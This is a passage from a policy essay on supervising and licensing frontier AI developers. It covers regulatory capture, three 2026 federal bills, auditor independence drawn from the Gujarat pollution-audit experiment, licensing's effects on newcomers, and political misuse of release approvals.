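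Closer contact does worsen the problem of regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they oversee instead of the public. The cause may be material, as when an examiner hopes for a well-paid job at the company. It may also be cultural, since people who spend years in the same meetings tend to adopt each other's assumptions about what is normal.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, in 2012 after about seven months. Segarra said that superiors had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that this was why it dismissed her, and a court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds. Her secret recordings of meetings became public in 2014. In one, a senior colleague called a Goldman deal "legal but shady". The recordings show supervisors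 worrying about how Goldman would react to their questions, but they don't establish why Segarra was dismissed.

Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, collects remedies from other industries. Agencies can move supervisors to a different company at least every five years, and make them wait several years before taking a job with a firm they supervised. They can examine one subject across all companies, invite outsiders to review the supervisors' work, appoint someone to argue the opposite case, or give several agencies overlapping responsibilities.

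Some of these remedies will have significant drawbacks in AI. A strict waiting period could leave the supervisor with fewer people able to judge the evidence, because a researcher who could earn millions at a developer may refuse a government job that rules out such work for years afterwards. Rotating examiners has smaller drawbacks, though with five developers, examiners and company staff will soon all know one another. Asking all five developers the same question in the same month looks like the best remedy for the effort, because it also lets a supervisor see when one company's idea of normal is unusual.

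Companies can also influence the law before any supervisor starts work. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the main bill in Congress and seemed to put the company's business interests ahead of its safety concerns. Developers know things that legislators need to know, so legislators shouldn't ignore their drafts. But a supervisor whose powers come from such a draft could be weak from the start, even if its staff are honest.

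### Three federal proposals

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broad draft of the Great American AI Act. It drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. In July the two representatives introduced its safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan has since revised that bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

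*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with its two new competitors. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

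| | Who would assess the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | Government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |

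An independent verification organization is a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes two tiers in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Large developers would need a yearly outside audit, and about five very large ones would also need a licensed verifier. The revision may have changed these details.

The verifiers could lose their licenses too. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a new under secretary of commerce would write rules on their funding, their conflicts of interest, and when they must correct their work or lose their license. Those rules should cover obsolete methods, because an honest verifier could still be running 2026's tests in 2029, and its clean reports would mean very little.

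The under secretary would also define "substantial modification", which is an improvement on New York's law, where each developer writes its own definition. But the July bill created the position in a single line of its definitions section, which is little basis for an office with so much to write and enforce.

The July penalties were heavier than New York's. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. At that rate, fines for a single violation would take 58 days to cancel out the $58 million gain from concealment in the earlier example.

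The MONITOR Act comes closest to a true license, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff had also praised the idea of placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Requiring approval guarantees that somebody looks at a model before the public gets it, but by itself the approval soon goes out of date.

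The SAFE AI Act comes closest to continuous supervision. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before public or internal use, so a developer couldn't avoid review by keeping a model to itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could also make companies set limits on how fast their models' abilities grow and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Annual visits would hardly be enough to enforce limits on how fast abilities grow.

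The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to stop a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, which is about eight flagship releases at OpenAI's recent pace. Until then, the secretary could halt a model without the evaluators who are supposed to judge whether it is dangerous. The text may change. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments from experts (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

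Hashim and colleagues describe these proposals as controlling companies mainly through evaluations and release decisions rather than license expiry dates. This suits a product that changes every few weeks but loses the benefits of a renewal date, so a yearly decision on the company itself would be a useful addition.

### Government staff or private verifiers?

Supporters of private verifiers argue that the government can't simply run the tests because nobody has developed good enough ones yet. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece on the June draft, makes this case and notes that the draft would have verifiers monitor risks continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year, so private examination could be continuous. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes this approach, said in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that a competitive market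 of verifiers would work better than perfect but fixed rules.

Competition could produce better tests. But if the government can't tell a good test from a bad one, it will also struggle to decide which verifiers deserve a license, so it needs skilled staff under either plan. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, which supports licensed verifiers, accepts that the country would still benefit from a strong government capability to measure AI.

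The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that government testing might be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry, since there are only about five frontier developers. It also warns that a requirement to test before release is effective only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. That would cover the standing teams in the earlier estimate and leave money for computing, if the government could hire the staff.

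These options can be combined. Government staff could hold the legal powers, decide what needs checking and hire private specialists for particular tests. The specialists would then answer to the supervisor instead of the developer.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, launched in October, set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline will produce audits well before Congress can pass a law. But a developer that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

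The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, in western India, where plants with high pollution potential must pay for a yearly environmental audit. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new audit system. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

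Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool. Other technicians returned to some of the plants unannounced and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The repeated measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference didn't come only from recruiting more honest people.

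The regulator had certified the auditors all along, so a license alone had not kept them honest. This weakens the argument that AI verifiers will do rigorous work because the Commerce Department could take away their licenses. The Foundation for American Innovation also expects developers to avoid verifiers with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. They probably would, but a developer with something to hide would also avoid strict verifiers.

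The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the common pool or the repeated measurements. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI. A technician can put a probe in the same chimney and measure its emissions, while two competent AI auditors may disagree about what to measure.

Still, a supervisor could copy most of the design. Developers would pay into a common fund, much as New York's law makes them share the cost of its AI office. The supervisor would draw up a list of qualified auditors and assign one to each developer at random, after excluding anyone with a financial interest. A second team would repeat part of each audit without warning. Some of the auditor's pay could depend on finding problems that the supervisor had planted with the developer's help.

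Random assignment gives less protection when only four or five organizations can do the work, since a developer will meet the same auditors repeatedly. Even then, an auditor wouldn't lose income for being strict. The supervisor would also have to set the scope of each audit. Otherwise a developer could still limit what the auditor sees, as Apollo Research accused OpenAI of doing.

### Would a license protect the biggest developers?

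Critics of licensing point out that it often benefits established companies. The Obama White House's *Occupational Licensing* (2015) found that licenses for workers usually raised prices, while most of the research it reviewed found no improvement in quality. In AI, a company with thousands of employees can assign fifty to the application. A new competitor might have to stop its research to answer the same questions, and might run out of money while waiting for approval. Large developers can also press for standards that match their existing practices.

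A high threshold would address much of the concern about newcomers. A start-up with little revenue wouldn't count as a large developer under the state laws, and a million-dollar audit is a small expense for a company that does count as one. The supervisor could also publish how long its reviews take, which would show whether newcomers wait longer.

A threshold helps less with open-weight models. If the standard required developers to monitor every use of their models and switch them off in an emergency, it would effectively ban open-weight models, because their developers can do neither. Companies that sell closed models would then gain customers. A ban might be right for a very dangerous model, but legislators should decide that openly instead of letting it follow from a technical requirement that closed-model companies helped to write.

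### Licensing without an agreed measure of safety

Bank supervisors can measure a bank's capital, and nuclear engineers can estimate how often a reactor's core is likely to be damaged. AI has no comparable measure of overall safety. Without one, a licensing authority could refuse a safe model, approve a dangerous one, or judge models by whatever is easiest to measure. Official approval might also persuade hospitals and banks to trust a system that nobody knows how to test properly.

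Wills sees this uncertainty as a reason for supervision. If nobody knows the right rules yet, the government should collect information, build expertise and keep the ability to respond, instead of fixing a standard now. An examiner can also make many useful findings without measuring a model's overall safety, such as that a company skipped a test it had promised to run or left hundreds of alerts unread.

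This gives an authority good grounds to punish broken promises, but little help in deciding whether to stop a careful company's model because it may be too dangerous. To decide that, officials would have to rely on disputed forecasts, and they would sometimes be wrong. It is reasonable to demand strong evidence before they stop such a model, but the evidence for a new danger may come too late. Legislators therefore also have to choose whether they would rather risk stopping a safe model or allowing a dangerous one.

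### Political control over releases

Officials can use their licensing power over a company for purposes unrelated to safety. President Nixon considered doing this with broadcasting licenses. In September 1972, while the *Washington Post* was investigating Watergate, he told aides that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" when its television stations came up for renewal. Groups that included Nixon associates then challenged the licenses of its two Florida stations. The challenges failed, but Katharine Graham, the paper's publisher, later wrote that defending the licenses had cost more than $1 million.

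The Trump administration's reviews of AI models have raised similar fears. Bullock writes that officials had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months, but their attitude changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. OpenAI restricted its June preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned open access.

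President Trump's order describes the reviews as voluntary for developers. The delay to GPT-5.6 was also short, and it was meant to address a serious danger. Officials would also deserve criticism if they knew that a model might help people break into hospitals or power grids and didn't ask for time to check.

The Center for American Progress seems to doubt that companies' cooperation is voluntary, since it puts "voluntarily" in quotation marks. In its view, the government's decision in July to clear GPT-5.6 for a broad launch made official approval a formal part of releasing a frontier model, although no statute requires it. A company that depends on the government for contracts or export permits may find its requests hard to refuse.

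No public evidence shows that officials treated OpenAI unfairly, but the criteria are secret, so outsiders couldn't tell if they had. If the government held one company's model for 12 days and another's for 40, the second model might be more dangerous, or its maker might have angered the president.

A statute could reduce this danger by limiting officials to listed grounds, requiring written reasons, setting a deadline and letting the company appeal to a court. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. That could be an improvement if the law also limits what officials may consider. Random assignment of auditors would also help, because officials couldn't send the harshest one to a company they disliked.

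But a statute also gives every later administration a power that no longer depends on anyone's cooperation, and the risk grows with the breadth of its terms. The Ban Superintelligence Act, a separate proposal for federal permits, would let the head of a new AI department define which AI counts as "advanced", according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. That discretion could put almost any developer in danger of breaking the law. The worst offenders could face 20 years in prison.

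Emergency powers are the hardest to protect from misuse, because a court can't review an order in advance when it must take effect within the hour. Congress could make each order expire after 14 days unless a judge extends it. A hostile administration could still hurt a company badly in those 14 days, for example by stopping its new model the week before a rival's launch.
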